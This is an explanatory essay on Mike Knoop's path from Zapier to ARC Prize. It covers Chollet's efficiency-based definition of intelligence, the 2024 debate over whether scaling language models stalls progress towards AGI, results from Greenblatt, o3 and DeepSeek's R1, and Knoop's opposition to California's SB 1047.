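# Mike Knoop on ARC Prize and why scaling language models is not AGI

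## From Zapier to a definition of intelligence, 2011 to early 2024

Mike Knoop is an American entrepreneur who co-founded the software company Zapier in 2011. In June 2024 he and the AI researcher François Chollet launched ARC Prize, a public competition that offers money for a program that can solve a set of visual puzzles. Most people find the puzzles easy, but the AI systems of the time mostly failed them. Knoop backed the competition because he had come to believe that making language models bigger would not by itself produce artificial general intelligence, or AGI. He defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, and just as efficiently. Much of his argument depends on this definition, though many people in the field use the term differently.

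### Zapier and the move into AI

CXOTalk's *Mike Knoop, Zapier* lists a degree in mechanical engineering from the University of Missouri, with research on finite element modeling, which simulates physical structures by dividing them into small pieces. Knoop was still a student when he joined Wade Foster and Bryan Helmig at a Startup Weekend, an event where teams build a product in a few days. Deep Tech Week's *Mike Knoop* places the event in Columbia, Missouri. Foster recalled on the podcast Modern CTO that the founders kept their day jobs and built the company on nights and weekends because it was hard to raise much money in central Missouri.

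Zapier connects other companies' software. A user sets up a rule, called a Zap, such as "when a sales lead fills in this Google form, draft an email in Gmail", and the software follows it every time. Most users are not programmers. Knoop ran product and engineering there until a change in AI research drew him away from management.

That change concerned large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values called parameters. Developers train it on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, then train it further to make it useful for answering questions or writing code. Scaling means training such a model with more parameters, data and computing power. Scaling had improved the models so steadily that, by 2024, Knoop regarded it as the main bet of the leading AI companies.

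In Sequoia Capital's *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, a podcast recorded two weeks after the launch, Knoop traced his change of direction to a January 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model produces intermediate steps before its answer. This improves the answer on many problems. The improvement surprised him because the underlying models had been available for more than a year and he thought he already knew what they could do. He gave up his executive role and went back to writing code, in the summer of 2022 according to Arize's *Zapier Founder Mike Knoop on Automation to AGI* (2024). He told Yang (2024), in *Zapier Co-Founder on AI Agents and the Path to AGI*, that he and Helmig then spent six to twelve months building prototypes. In March 2023 the founders declared a "code red" over AI and gave the whole staff a week away from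 their normal jobs to learn the new tools.

### What the products taught him

One of the early products let a person or a program send Zapier a plain-English instruction, such as a request to find the latest email from a colleague. A language model turned the instruction into the exact settings that Gmail or another service required. But models hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible but false output, and some errors do more harm than others. In *Mike Knoop, co-founder of Zapier, on Zapier's LLM-powered future*, Knoop told Asplund in the spring of 2023 that a user might happily let a model write a message on Slack, the workplace chat service, but not want it to pick the channel. Zapier therefore let users fix such values in advance. They could also restrict the model to drafting emails, so that a person still pressed send.

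The gains could be very large when a person checked the results. Zapier publishes templates that show customers what they might automate, and each contractor used to write about ten a day. After an employee built a system that generated templates with a language model, each contractor reviewed about 1,000 a day in a spreadsheet and discarded the bad ones. Nobody repaired the failures, because new templates were so easy to make. Knoop described this to Sequoia Capital as moving the human from the "do loop" to the "review loop".

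Agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions without a person checking each one, lack that protection. Zapier released agents of this kind in early 2024, and Knoop was surprised by how narrowly customers used them. Customers gave them personal chores and team tasks where a mistake one time in ten did little harm. Raising reliability to 95 or 99 percent could take days of adjusting the instructions, and was still not enough for riskier work. Errors also compound over a long task. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish ten steps without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time.

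Zapier's older software, by contrast, did exactly the same thing on every run, which made it trustworthy but also fragile and hard to set up. Knoop wanted a system as flexible as a language model and as exact as a conventional program. Reliability still concerned him after he left product work. The show notes of a Weights & Biases podcast from his time as head of Ndea, the lab he and Chollet founded in January 2025, list it as what he considers the biggest hurdle to adopting automation.

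This experience does not show that language models are unable to reach AGI, since unreliable software can become reliable and a company selling automation sees only some of what models can do. But it left Knoop with a practical question about which weaknesses Zapier could wait for larger models to fix and which it had to engineer around. To find out, he began to study the tests that researchers use to measure AI, which led him back to a paper by Chollet that he had heard about on a podcast in 2020 and put aside.

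### Chollet's definition

Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that the field had been measuring the wrong thing. Researchers tested how well a system performed a task. Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently it learned new tasks, relative to what it knew at the start and what it went through on the way. Leaving out some weights and averages, his formula is:

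> intelligence = the average, over all tasks in a scope, of (skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

The scope is the set of tasks someone wants to compare systems on. Chollet does not believe in intelligence across every conceivable task, so the scope for human-like general intelligence is roughly the range of tasks people can learn. Skill is the level of performance a system must reach on each task.

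The other terms come from algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that measures the complexity of something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Generalization difficulty measures how far the real task departs from the practice material, based on how much of a full solution is missing from the shortest program that performs perfectly on that material. The difficulty is zero if that program already handles the real task, and high if the task contains situations that practice gave no hint of.

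Priors are the share of the solution that the system has before it starts, whether from evolution, a programmer or earlier training. Experience is the share it picks up while learning the task. Only relevant information that is new to the system counts as experience, so seeing the same example twice adds nothing. The denominator is the sum of priors and experience, so if two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, the one that needed half as much prior knowledge and experience scores twice as high.

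Nobody can compute this formula for a real AI system, because there is no general procedure for finding the length of the shortest program. The formula is useful as a guide to what a fair comparison must hold constant.

Chollet also explains how a developer can "buy" skill. His extreme case is a hash table, which stores items and looks them up again. If it holds enough recorded situations from a game, each paired with a good move, it will play well by retrieving the closest match, but it can't handle a situation unlike those it has stored. In the formula, more training data raises the experience term, and as the data comes to cover everything in the test, the generalization difficulty falls towards zero. A system can therefore score high on the game with an intelligence close to nil. Hand-coding the solution has a similar effect by adding to the priors.

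Chollet's real-world example was OpenAI Five, a system that beat champion players at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. It had practiced for the equivalent of 45,000 years on a version of the game limited to 16 of its more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

Knoop makes the same point with card and board games. He told Sequoia Capital that AI systems had beaten people at chess, Go, poker and Diplomacy, yet nobody could take a system built for one of these games and simply retrain it to win at another, whereas a person can pick up a new card game in about an hour. This overstates the difficulty of retraining, since DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single algorithm in 2017. But AlphaZero trained separately for each game and played millions of games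 against itself, so the contrast with a person still holds, and the example better supports a claim about how efficiently systems learn than one about whether they can be retrained.

### The economic definition

The best-known alternative defines AGI as a system that can do most of the economically valuable work that people do. Knoop attributed its popularity to OpenAI, whose agreement with Microsoft used a similar definition, and thought the investor Vinod Khosla might have coined it.

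There is a good case for the economic definition. Most people will notice if machines take over work, and a worker who loses a job to software is no better off because the software needed a great deal of training data. Employers and governments can also observe which jobs a system does, but no one can directly observe the quantities in Chollet's formula. Chollet himself accepts that task performance is the right measure when the goal is to get the task done. Knoop called the economic definition "a fine goal", and in June 2024 he thought existing designs might already be close to it.

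He objected that reaching it would reveal more about the work most people do than about general intelligence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* argues that developers can train systems for jobs they know about in advance, and that success at those jobs hides how a system would cope with a problem its makers did not foresee. This mattered to Knoop because of its implications for research. If systems could only repeat kinds of work people had already mastered, he argued, the pace of discovery would always depend on the people directing them.

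The disagreement is partly about what AGI should mean. The economic definition is based on what a system can do to the labor market, and Chollet's is based on how it will behave in situations it wasn't prepared for. A system could meet one definition without meeting the other. Chollet's paper sets no threshold for calling a system "general". ARC Prize sets the threshold at human learning efficiency, and Knoop does too.

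*On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 reply to Chollet in dialogue form, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. This objection does not seriously damage Knoop's position, since he needs only the weaker claim that a system without efficient learning lacks something people have. But it does weaken his repeated claim that Chollet's definition is the correct one.

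### The puzzles

Chollet's paper came with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. He published 800 of its 1,000 puzzles and held back the other 200. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of colored grids, and in every pair a hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input, choosing the size of the output grid and filling in every cell. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong, but Chollet allowed three attempts.

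One of the published training puzzles uses green cells on a black background. In the first example, six green cells form two small overlapping diamonds, each with one black cell in the middle. The output is identical except that the two middle cells are yellow. Several rules could explain this, such as every black cell between two green ones turning yellow.

The second example rules that out. In its longer, broken trail of green, several black cells between two green ones stay black, as does a cell with green on three sides. Only a cell with green on all four sides changes. A third example has a larger closed outline, and its whole interior turns yellow, including cells that touch green on just one side. By now most people will have worked out that the rule is to fill in any area that green completely encloses, treating green cells that touch at the corners as an unbroken wall. The test grid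 is much bigger and has many green outlines, and the solver fills only the closed ones.

The puzzles require no language or schooling, only what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic understanding that people are born with or develop very early in childhood. Chollet's list begins with the idea that cells that belong together form an object, which persists when something else covers part of it. It also includes the idea that a process can have a goal, and counting and comparing small numbers. The last group is simple geometry, such as lines, symmetry, rotation and the difference between inside and outside, which the green puzzle depends on.

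The design is a practical substitute for the formula. Chollet could not measure a system's priors, so he chose puzzles that should need only a small, shared set of them. He kept experience low by giving only a few examples, and tried to keep generalization difficulty high by making each puzzle different. Kamradt, whom Knoop recruited in early 2024 to help run ARC Prize, explained the aim in *How the cofounder of Zapier recruited me* using the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 but could not play checkers. He expected that if every puzzle was different, a system would have to learn new skills as it went to solve them.

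Chollet listed some of the substitute's gaps himself. He had no measure of how much generalization each puzzle required, and he had not shown that a good score predicted ability at anything else. The score also doesn't adjust for a system's prior knowledge or training. A model trained on much of the internet and a program that knows only the core concepts get the same score for the same answers, although they would rate very differently under the formula.

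Knoop was more confident. When he returned to the test, he expected scores to have risen towards human level, as they had on most other tests, but found that progress had slowed. He thought the fact that it had remained unsolved since 2019 was probably the strongest evidence that Chollet's definition was right. An unsolved test is limited support for that conclusion, particularly when, by Knoop's own account, few researchers had heard of it.

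## The 2024 argument that progress had stalled

When Knoop and Chollet announced ARC Prize on June 11, 2024, they told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, that progress towards AGI had stalled. Language models were improving quickly at the time, and much of the industry expected them to keep doing so. Knoop's argument had four steps:

1. General intelligence means learning new skills efficiently, and ARC-AGI-1 tests this more directly than any other benchmark.
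2. As developers scaled language models, scores on other tests rose to human level faster and faster. The best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 20 percent in 2020 to 34 percent in 2024, while average people score about 85 percent.
3. Scaling was therefore giving models more patterns to recall and reapply, without making them better at learning something new.
4. Nearly all the money and attention was going to language models, so progress towards AGI had stalled and would restart only with new ideas.

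The slow rise from 20 to 34 percent is poor evidence about scaling, because the contests ran offline on modest hardware and the largest models could not enter. The gains came from methods other than scaling. Knoop told Sequoia Capital that entrants reached about 30 percent by studying the published puzzles, writing a library of small grid operations by hand, and having a computer try combinations until one fitted the examples. Jack Cole then took the lead with a small language model. He trained it on millions of artificial puzzles and, during the test, trained it a little more on each new puzzle before it answered. Chollet told Patel that without this extra training during the test, such a model would score only 1 or 2 percent.

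Direct attempts with large models are better evidence, and they supported Knoop's argument. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, scored zero on the public puzzles, according to Chollet. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was far more capable at almost everything else. Yet ARC Prize (2024) reported that it scored only 9 percent on the public puzzles and 5 percent on a new semi-private set of unpublished puzzles for testing commercial models.

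### What Knoop thought was missing

Knoop told Sequoia Capital that language models do "very high dimensional memorization". They store patterns from their training data and apply them to closely related problems, but they can't combine what they know to handle something really new. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The ARC Prize*, a podcast recorded four weeks after the launch, he said that the models were useful because they could generalize to some extent, but that this ability had not improved since 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind these models.

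One objection to this view is that larger models need fewer examples in a prompt to pick up a task, which looks like better learning. Knoop attributed this to larger models having already stored more tasks of the same kind, so that fewer examples are enough to identify the right one. This is possible, but it is hard to tell from a model's answers alone whether it is learning better or has stored more tasks.

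He also described an experiment with BERT, an early transformer. Researchers generated thousands of small logic problems in two ways. A model trained on one kind solved new problems of that kind perfectly, but its accuracy on the other kind fell below 50 percent as the chains of reasoning got longer. The researchers then set the network's values by hand, and the same design solved both kinds perfectly. Knoop concluded that the transformer might be good enough and that the training method was at fault. So the "new idea" he was asking for could be a better way to train a transformer, or a program built around one, and did not have to replace language models.

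### Patel's case for scaling

Patel spent the first hour of the episode arguing with Chollet, and Knoop joined for the last half hour, mostly to explain the prize. Chollet said that language models store many small programs and retrieve whichever one fits. His example was the Caesar cipher, which hides a message by shifting every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. He said that models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but would fail with a shift of nine, although the procedure is the same.

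Patel replied that people need drilling too. Children spend years on algebra before they learn calculus, and nobody says they have merely memorized it. He also brought up Google's Gemini 1.5, which learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after researchers put a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt. Chollet assumed the model had found a suitable template in its vast training data. He gave no evidence for this, and the same explanation could cover almost any success. Patel complained that whenever a model handled something new, Chollet just called it interpolation.

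Chollet's better answer was that the program that solves an ARC puzzle is usually very short, so a model that could put together even simple new programs ought to manage it. Patel granted that this was a fair point but doubted that low scores would last, because scores on other tests had risen slowly for a while and then quickly. On one set of coding problems, models had gone from solving a problem once in a thousand attempts to once in a hundred, then once in ten, then almost every time. If ARC-AGI-1 followed the same course, a few years of slow gains would not mean that progress had stalled.

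Chollet and Patel were closer than the episode's title, "LLMs won't lead to AGI", suggests. Chollet agreed that language models generalize to a degree, because they have to compress what they learn. Patel's most optimistic friends agreed that scale alone was not enough. They expected developers to add slower, more deliberate reasoning by rewarding models for chains of thought that ended in correct answers. They thought this would be fairly easy, but Chollet thought it was the hard part. He doubted that a language model would score 80 percent within a year, but said that if one did, without training designed to anticipate the test, AI would "quite possibly" be on track for AGI.

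Knoop went by a rule of thumb from an early Zapier data scientist: "the longer it takes, the longer it takes." Before the contest, he expected a solution to take at least three or four years. On The Cognitive Revolution, he said he suspected that current architectures would reach perhaps 50 or 60 percent, short of the 85 percent needed to win the grand prize.

### Closed research and the prize rules

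Knoop also blamed secrecy. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper gave no technical detail, and Google's Gemini paper did not explain how the model handled very long inputs. He contrasted this with earlier language model research, in which each group could start from the last one's work because it was public. In 2014, Ilya Sutskever and colleagues at Google published a way to turn one sequence of words into another. Researchers at Jacobs University in Germany built on it, Google's transformer paper built on their work, and Sutskever and Alec Radford used the transformer at OpenAI to create the GPT models.

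Investors also favored language models. By Knoop's rough count, they put about $20 billion into language model startups in 2023 and a couple of hundred million into startups trying something else. Chollet went further, giving Patel an unverifiable estimate that OpenAI had set back AGI by perhaps five to ten years.

Secrecy also makes the claim of a stall harder to check. Knoop told Sequoia Capital that most of the leading labs did not really believe scale was enough and were working on new ideas internally. If so, they could have been making progress without publishing it.

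The prize rules were meant to reward efficiency and openness. The pool was a little over $1 million, including $500,000 for the first team to reach 85 percent on 100 private puzzles. Another $100,000 would be awarded in 2024 whether or not any team reached 85 percent, half for the top scores and half for the best paper. Each entry could run for up to 12 hours on a single P100, an older Nvidia chip, or about seven minutes per puzzle. Entries had no internet access, so they could not use GPT-4o or other commercial models, or leak the puzzles.

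Knoop defended the limit on computing power with Chollet's definition. With unlimited power, a program could try every possible rule until one worked, whereas a person seems to consider only three to five. But the limit applied only during the test, and Knoop confirmed to The Cognitive Revolution that entrants could train their systems beforehand for as long as they liked. A team could therefore generate an enormous number of similar puzzles and train on those, which he acknowledged was a flaw.

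Winners had to put their code in the public domain to collect any money. Knoop said the contest would run every year until someone published a solution, even if a company beat the test privately. Cole's team, MindsAI, finished 2024 with the highest score, 55.5 percent, but kept its code private and gave up its claim to a prize. ARC Prize later admitted that the incentive did not suit well-funded startups.

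### Greenblatt's result

Within days of the launch, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2024) reported a score of about 50 percent with GPT-4o in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, using a method he had developed in about six days. He gave the model each puzzle as an image and in several text formats, along with worked examples of careful reasoning. The model had to work out the rule and write a short Python program to apply it, about 5,000 times per puzzle.

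Greenblatt then ran every program on the example grids, for which the puzzle gives the correct outputs. He showed GPT-4o the 12 most promising programs with their outputs and asked it to correct the programs, which yielded about 3,000 more attempts. Finally, he submitted the three most common answers from the programs that got all the examples right. The corrections alone raised the score from 37 to 50 percent.

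The "SoTA" in Greenblatt's title stands for "state of the art", meaning the best result so far, but he soon had to qualify that claim. His score of 50 percent came from a sample of the public evaluation puzzles, while the earlier record of 34 percent came from the private ones. Commenters pointed out that the system behind that record had also scored more than 50 percent on the public puzzles. Greenblatt agreed and said he would not have claimed the record if he had known.

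One commenter found a similar problem in ARC Prize's chart, which compared AI scores on the private puzzles with a human average of 85 percent. The human average came from workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, who were tested on the much easier training puzzles. Greenblatt's system scored 72 percent on training puzzles that he had held back. So the gap between people and machines was much smaller than it looked on the chart, at least for a machine allowed thousands of attempts.

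ARC Prize responded with a second leaderboard. According to *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, entries could use the internet and commercial models within a cost limit, but could not win a prize. Greenblatt's method, now with 2,048 programs per puzzle by ARC Prize's account, scored 42 percent on the public puzzles and 43 percent on the semi-private ones. The similar scores make it unlikely that GPT-4o had simply memorized the published answers. Knoop didn't think it had, though he suspected it had learned from programs written for earlier contests and posted online.

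He told Sequoia Capital that the result could look like evidence for scale, since a model with more training data can write more programs that are nearly right. But he thought the loop of writing, testing and selecting programs was itself a new idea. Chollet had already told Patel on the day of the launch that adding a program interpreter to a language model was legitimate, and that the way forward was to let a neural network guide a search through possible programs.

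Even so, one person carried out the idea in six days with no new training. That fits the expectation of Patel's friends that the missing piece would be easy to add. A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that if any use of Python counts as a new approach, the claim that AI needs one means little.

Greenblatt went further, writing that "progress has not stalled" and arguing that the model must have been learning something from the examples in its prompt. He reasoned that a score of 50 percent must require at least a little learning on each puzzle, and that picking the best of a few thousand programs could not supply all of it, since a few thousand random programs would be useless.

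His numbers also show how inefficient that learning was. Each doubling of the number of programs added only about three percentage points, and he estimated that his method would need around two million programs per puzzle to reach 70 percent. That is poor performance if intelligence is defined by efficiency, so Knoop's claim about human-like learning remains largely intact. Knoop's claim that the whole field had stalled looks weaker, because GPT-4o's score on unpublished puzzles had risen from 5 to 43 percent without any change to the model.

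Some of GPT-4o's failures came from trouble reading the grids rather than from poor reasoning. Patel had pointed out that models received the grids as strings of numbers, which a person would also find hard to interpret. Chollet answered that the grids are small and that models handle the format well after training on similar puzzles. Greenblatt found that images didn't solve the problem, because GPT-4o could not read the colors in grids larger than 12 by 12 and read them poorly even at 8 by 8. When he gave it better text descriptions and examples, its score with 1,024 programs rose from 25 to 30 percent.

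That is an improvement, but a small one compared with the gap between GPT-4o and people. Greenblatt thought that a smart person working only from the text would still do much better than the model. Knoop told The Cognitive Revolution that neural networks were already good at perception, so it was not the hard part. He overlooked how bad GPT-4o was at reading grids, but he was probably right that guessing the rule was the main difficulty.

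By December 2024 he had changed his position. An ARC Prize post, unsigned but evidently by Knoop, said that progress was "no longer stalled", though AGI still needed new ideas. It credited much of the change to o1, a model OpenAI had released in preview in September, which reasons at length before answering.

### Regulation and catastrophic risk

Knoop's views on regulation followed from his belief that nobody yet knew how to build AGI. He told Sequoia Capital that the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was a "mythical story" based on reasoning rather than evidence. He thought regulators should base their decisions on what existing systems can and can't do. He acknowledged the case for a pause if the risk was high enough, but feared it would cut off good futures too early. He thought AGI still needed ideas from students, young people and outsiders, and might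 never arrive without them.

He also expected society to have time to react. He thought AGI would come in a series of steps, and that the first use of a solution to ARC would be a "boring" one, making business software more reliable.

This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. Scaling is expensive and fairly visible, so governments have some chance of anticipating its results. A missing idea could come from anywhere and might run on cheap hardware. Knoop guessed that a model with 7 billion parameters, small even in 2024, and 10,000 lines of code could solve ARC-AGI-1, and he wanted the winner to make the code public. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, worried that so small a system might have no room for the understanding of human values that large language models learn from text. When Labenz asked what would happen if computers could search for new AI designs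 automatically, Knoop again said that the near future would be boring and that policy should not be based on hypothetical futures.

SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models, was a practical test of these views. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), it would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause or enable a "critical harm" before using or releasing it, take reasonable care to prevent such harm, publish a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down. Knoop was the fifth of 228 people to sign *Open Letter*, which asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. The signatories supported regulation "grounded in evidence" but argued that SB 1047 would stifle open-source AI.

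That worry had some basis. The bill called for developers to guard against "unsafe post-training modifications", which is difficult once anyone can download and retrain a model. Researchers outside the big companies depend on downloadable models, and Knoop was counting on those researchers for new ideas.

Supporters of the bill thought its critics exaggerated its requirements. Greenblatt, who addressed Knoop by name, noted that it applied only to companies that spent at least $100 million on training a model. These companies would have to measure dangerous capabilities, which costs little by comparison, and add safeguards if the results were bad. If Knoop was right that language models would not become dangerous, the tests would find nothing and the companies would lose little, but if he was wrong, the tests might matter a great deal. This is a good reply, particularly to someone who wanted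 policy to depend on what systems can do, because such a policy requires somebody to measure it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson added in *In Support of SB 1047* that people could back the bill without expecting AI to suddenly improve itself and take over. He agreed that a federal law would be better, but he saw almost no chance of one soon and noted that nearly every major AI company was based in California or did business there.

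Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In a December post, ARC Prize said the veto was correct because AGI still required innovation, and attributed the whole debate to the belief that scaling would lead to AGI. In the same post, it announced that progress had resumed. Greenblatt had argued that evidence of faster progress should make people more cautious, but Knoop gave no sign that it had changed his mind about the bill.

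Knoop had also hoped that policymakers would use ARC as a public measure of how close AGI was. ARC is less useful for judging danger, since a model could help someone write malicious software while failing its colored-grid puzzles. Knoop and Chollet (2025) wrote in *ARC Prize Foundation* that they were not trying to measure AI risk.

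## Test-time adaptation, o3, R1 and the founding of Ndea, late 2024 to early 2025

The first ARC Prize contest closed in November 2024 without a grand prize winner. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,430 teams took part and that the best prize-eligible entry solved 53.5 percent of the private puzzles. MindsAI solved 55.5 percent but was ineligible for the prize. Researchers also submitted 47 papers.

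### Training during the test

Both of the top teams used test-time training, the extra training on each new puzzle that had already given Cole the lead before the contest. A typical version works like this:

1. Before the contest, the team trains a language model on a large number of ARC-style puzzles, so that it knows the format and the common operations.
2. When a new puzzle arrives, the program turns its examples into practice questions. If there are three examples, it can hide the output of one and ask the model to predict it from the other two. That gives three questions.
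3. The program makes more questions by rotating and mirroring the grids. There are eight ways to do this, so three questions become 24, and swapping colors produces many more.
4. The model trains briefly on these questions, which adjusts its parameters towards the rule behind this one puzzle.
5. The adjusted model answers the real question, often in several orientations, and the program submits the answer that comes up most consistently. It then discards the adjustments and starts the next puzzle with the original model.

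In the puzzle about green outlines, for example, swapping green for red turns the rule into "fill any area that red completely encloses". Training on both versions pushes the model to learn the idea of enclosure rather than the particular color.

This is literally learning, and from very few examples, so it comes closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than a fixed model does. But the model needs a lot of practice beforehand, and a person has to build into the program the fact that rotating a whole puzzle doesn't change its logic. Both would count as priors in Chollet's formula.

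The contest also exposed a weakness in ARC-AGI-1, which was running out of puzzles that required anything new. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) mentioned that a large combination of contest entries, all running on little computing power, could solve 81 percent of the private puzzles. In 2020, a combination of programs that tried many possible rules had already solved nearly half.

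### OpenAI's o3

Knoop predicted that the solution to ARC-AGI would come from an outsider, "not a commercial lab training massive models". In October 2024 he called OpenAI's o1 the biggest real improvement in generalization in a commercial model since GPT-2 in 2019. But *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) presented o1 as another approach that could not beat the test. o1's accuracy rose by roughly equal steps each time its computing power multiplied, which is what happens when a program tries more and more possibilities. Knoop saw the same pattern in Greenblatt's method, and estimated that it would need over 100 million programs per puzzle to win.

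Eight weeks later, on December 20, OpenAI announced o3. ARC Prize had tested it on the 100 semi-private puzzles at two levels of computing power. With six attempts per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7 percent and produced about 335,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5 percent and produced about 57 million tokens per puzzle. The second run used about 172 times as much computing power as the first and scored 11.8 percentage points higher.

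ARC Prize now estimates that the smaller run cost $26 per puzzle and the larger one $4,560, compared with the roughly $5 it had paid people. OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by the price of another OpenAI model, and it has since twice changed the price it uses. Neither run could win the grand prize, which required public code and modest hardware.

In his report on the test, Chollet said that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating, but that o3 was not AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles. Knoop was just as impressed. In January 2025 he described o3 as "the first practical, general implementation of a computer adapting to novel unseen problems".

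### A new idea or more scaling?

Whether o3 supported Knoop's 2024 argument depends on how it worked, which OpenAI did not disclose. Chollet thought o3 proved that new ideas were necessary, since no amount of extra computing power would have got GPT-4 to the same score. He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of thought while another model judged which were promising, much as AlphaZero looks ahead in chess. If he was right, o3 closely resembled the systems he and Knoop had been recommending.

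Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, disagreed. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), he argued that there was no evidence of such a search. OpenAI had announced o3 only three months after o1, so the simplest explanation was that it used the same method on a larger scale. The token counts work out at about 55,000 per attempt, which fits his view because a single model could write that many in one go. OpenAI could then have taken the most common answer from the 1,024 attempts.

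If Lambert was right, the new idea was to reward a model for chains of thought that end in correct answers, as OpenAI did with o1. Much of the later progress then came from scaling it. In June 2024, Patel's friends had expected roughly this.

Knoop's narrowest claim held up, because models like GPT-4o never came close to these scores without help. His forecasts of a wait of several years and a ceiling of 50 or 60 percent were much less accurate. By January 2025 he was stating the claim more carefully, writing that "scaling up pure LLM pretraining is not the path". Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so this version did not rule out scaling the later stages, and Knoop was soon predicting that scaling them would work.

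### The objection about training

OpenAI had trained o3 on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, argued that the announcement gave many viewers the impression that o3 took the test without such training, as a person would. He accepted that the rules allowed the training, but complained that nobody had tested a version of o3 without it, so nobody knew how much it contributed to the score. He also objected that the published charts left out other research, including work at MIT that had scored about halfway between o1 and o3.

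Chollet replied that the public training set is meant for training, and OpenAI staff said that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data. The test puzzles also differed from the training puzzles. These points defend the comparison with the contest entries well, since those entries had trained on the same training puzzles and many more. They don't help much with the comparison to GPT-4o or to people. Chollet agreed that the missing test should have been run.

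The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 provides some indirect evidence. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that it scored 41 percent at low reasoning effort and 53 percent at medium. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score. OpenAI said it had not trained this model directly on ARC puzzles, although its training data probably included some from the web.

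The released o3 was a different model, adapted for chat, and it ran with less computing power. Any of these changes could have lowered the score, so the lower scores do not show that the earlier result came from training on the test's format. Even 53 percent is about ten times GPT-4o's result, so much of the improvement did not depend on direct training with ARC puzzles.

### DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1

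Knoop learned more about how reasoning models work in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero and R1. DeepSeek published the models' parameters and a paper on how it had trained them. Knoop welcomed this, though he called the models "nearly" open source because DeepSeek had not published everything needed to rebuild them from scratch.

Both models started from DeepSeek's language model V3. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using only reinforcement learning, without showing it examples of good reasoning. The model attempted problems in areas such as math and coding, where a program could check the answers, and the training strengthened the chains of thought that led to correct ones. R1-Zero's reasoning was sometimes hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 DeepSeek added supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples.

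Knoop compared R1-Zero and R1 with OpenAI's models in ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025). The o3 costs are the figures he gave then, which ARC Prize later revised.

| System | Semi-private ARC-AGI-1 score | Average tokens per puzzle | Average cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 14% | 11,000 | $0.11 |
| R1 | 15.8% | 6,000 | $0.06 |
| o1, low effort | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
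| o1, medium effort | 31% | 13,000 | $0.79 |
| o1, high effort | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |
| December o3, smaller run | 75.7% | 335,000 | $20 |
| December o3, larger run | 87.5% | 57 million | $3,400 |

Most people paid more attention to R1, but Knoop thought R1-Zero was more important. People have to produce worked examples of reasoning for each field, which is expensive. He suspected this was why o1 did surprisingly badly at professional law compared with math and logic. R1-Zero scored almost as well as R1 without any of these examples, and Knoop saw little of the reported incoherence when he tested it on ARC. He concluded that a model could learn to reason without human examples wherever a program could check its answers, though it would still need them to reason well across a wider range of subjects. He saw R1-Zero as the prototype of a way to scale AI "with zero human bottlenecks".

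Two low scores were weak evidence for this conclusion. The difference between 14 and 15.8 percent is about two puzzles in a hundred, and similar results at that level are little evidence of whether human examples matter at 80 percent. R1-Zero also used nearly twice as many tokens as R1. V3 had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including human reasoning, before the reinforcement learning began.

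Knoop predicted that a scaled-up successor to R1-Zero could beat ARC-AGI-1 without human examples. Commercial models have since beaten the test, but their makers do not disclose enough about training to show whether he was right.

### Paying for reliability

Knoop expected reasoning models to increase demand for computing power, although US technology shares had just fallen sharply because R1 seemed to show that good AI needed less of it. Customers could now pay for more accuracy by letting a model work longer, so he expected spending to move from training to inference, the running of finished models. Zapier's customers still didn't trust agents because the agents were unreliable, and he thought they would use far more AI if they could buy reliability.

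The April 2025 tests gave this some support. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini model doubled its ARC-AGI-1 score, from 21 to 42 percent, when it moved from low to medium effort. But ARC Prize also found that o3 at high effort often used more tokens to reach the same answer, and that the answers that took longest were most likely to be wrong. Still, extra computing power continued to improve results during the year. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) called the "refinement loop" the defining theme of 2025. In a refinement loop, a system repeatedly proposes a solution to a task, gets feedback and improves the solution.

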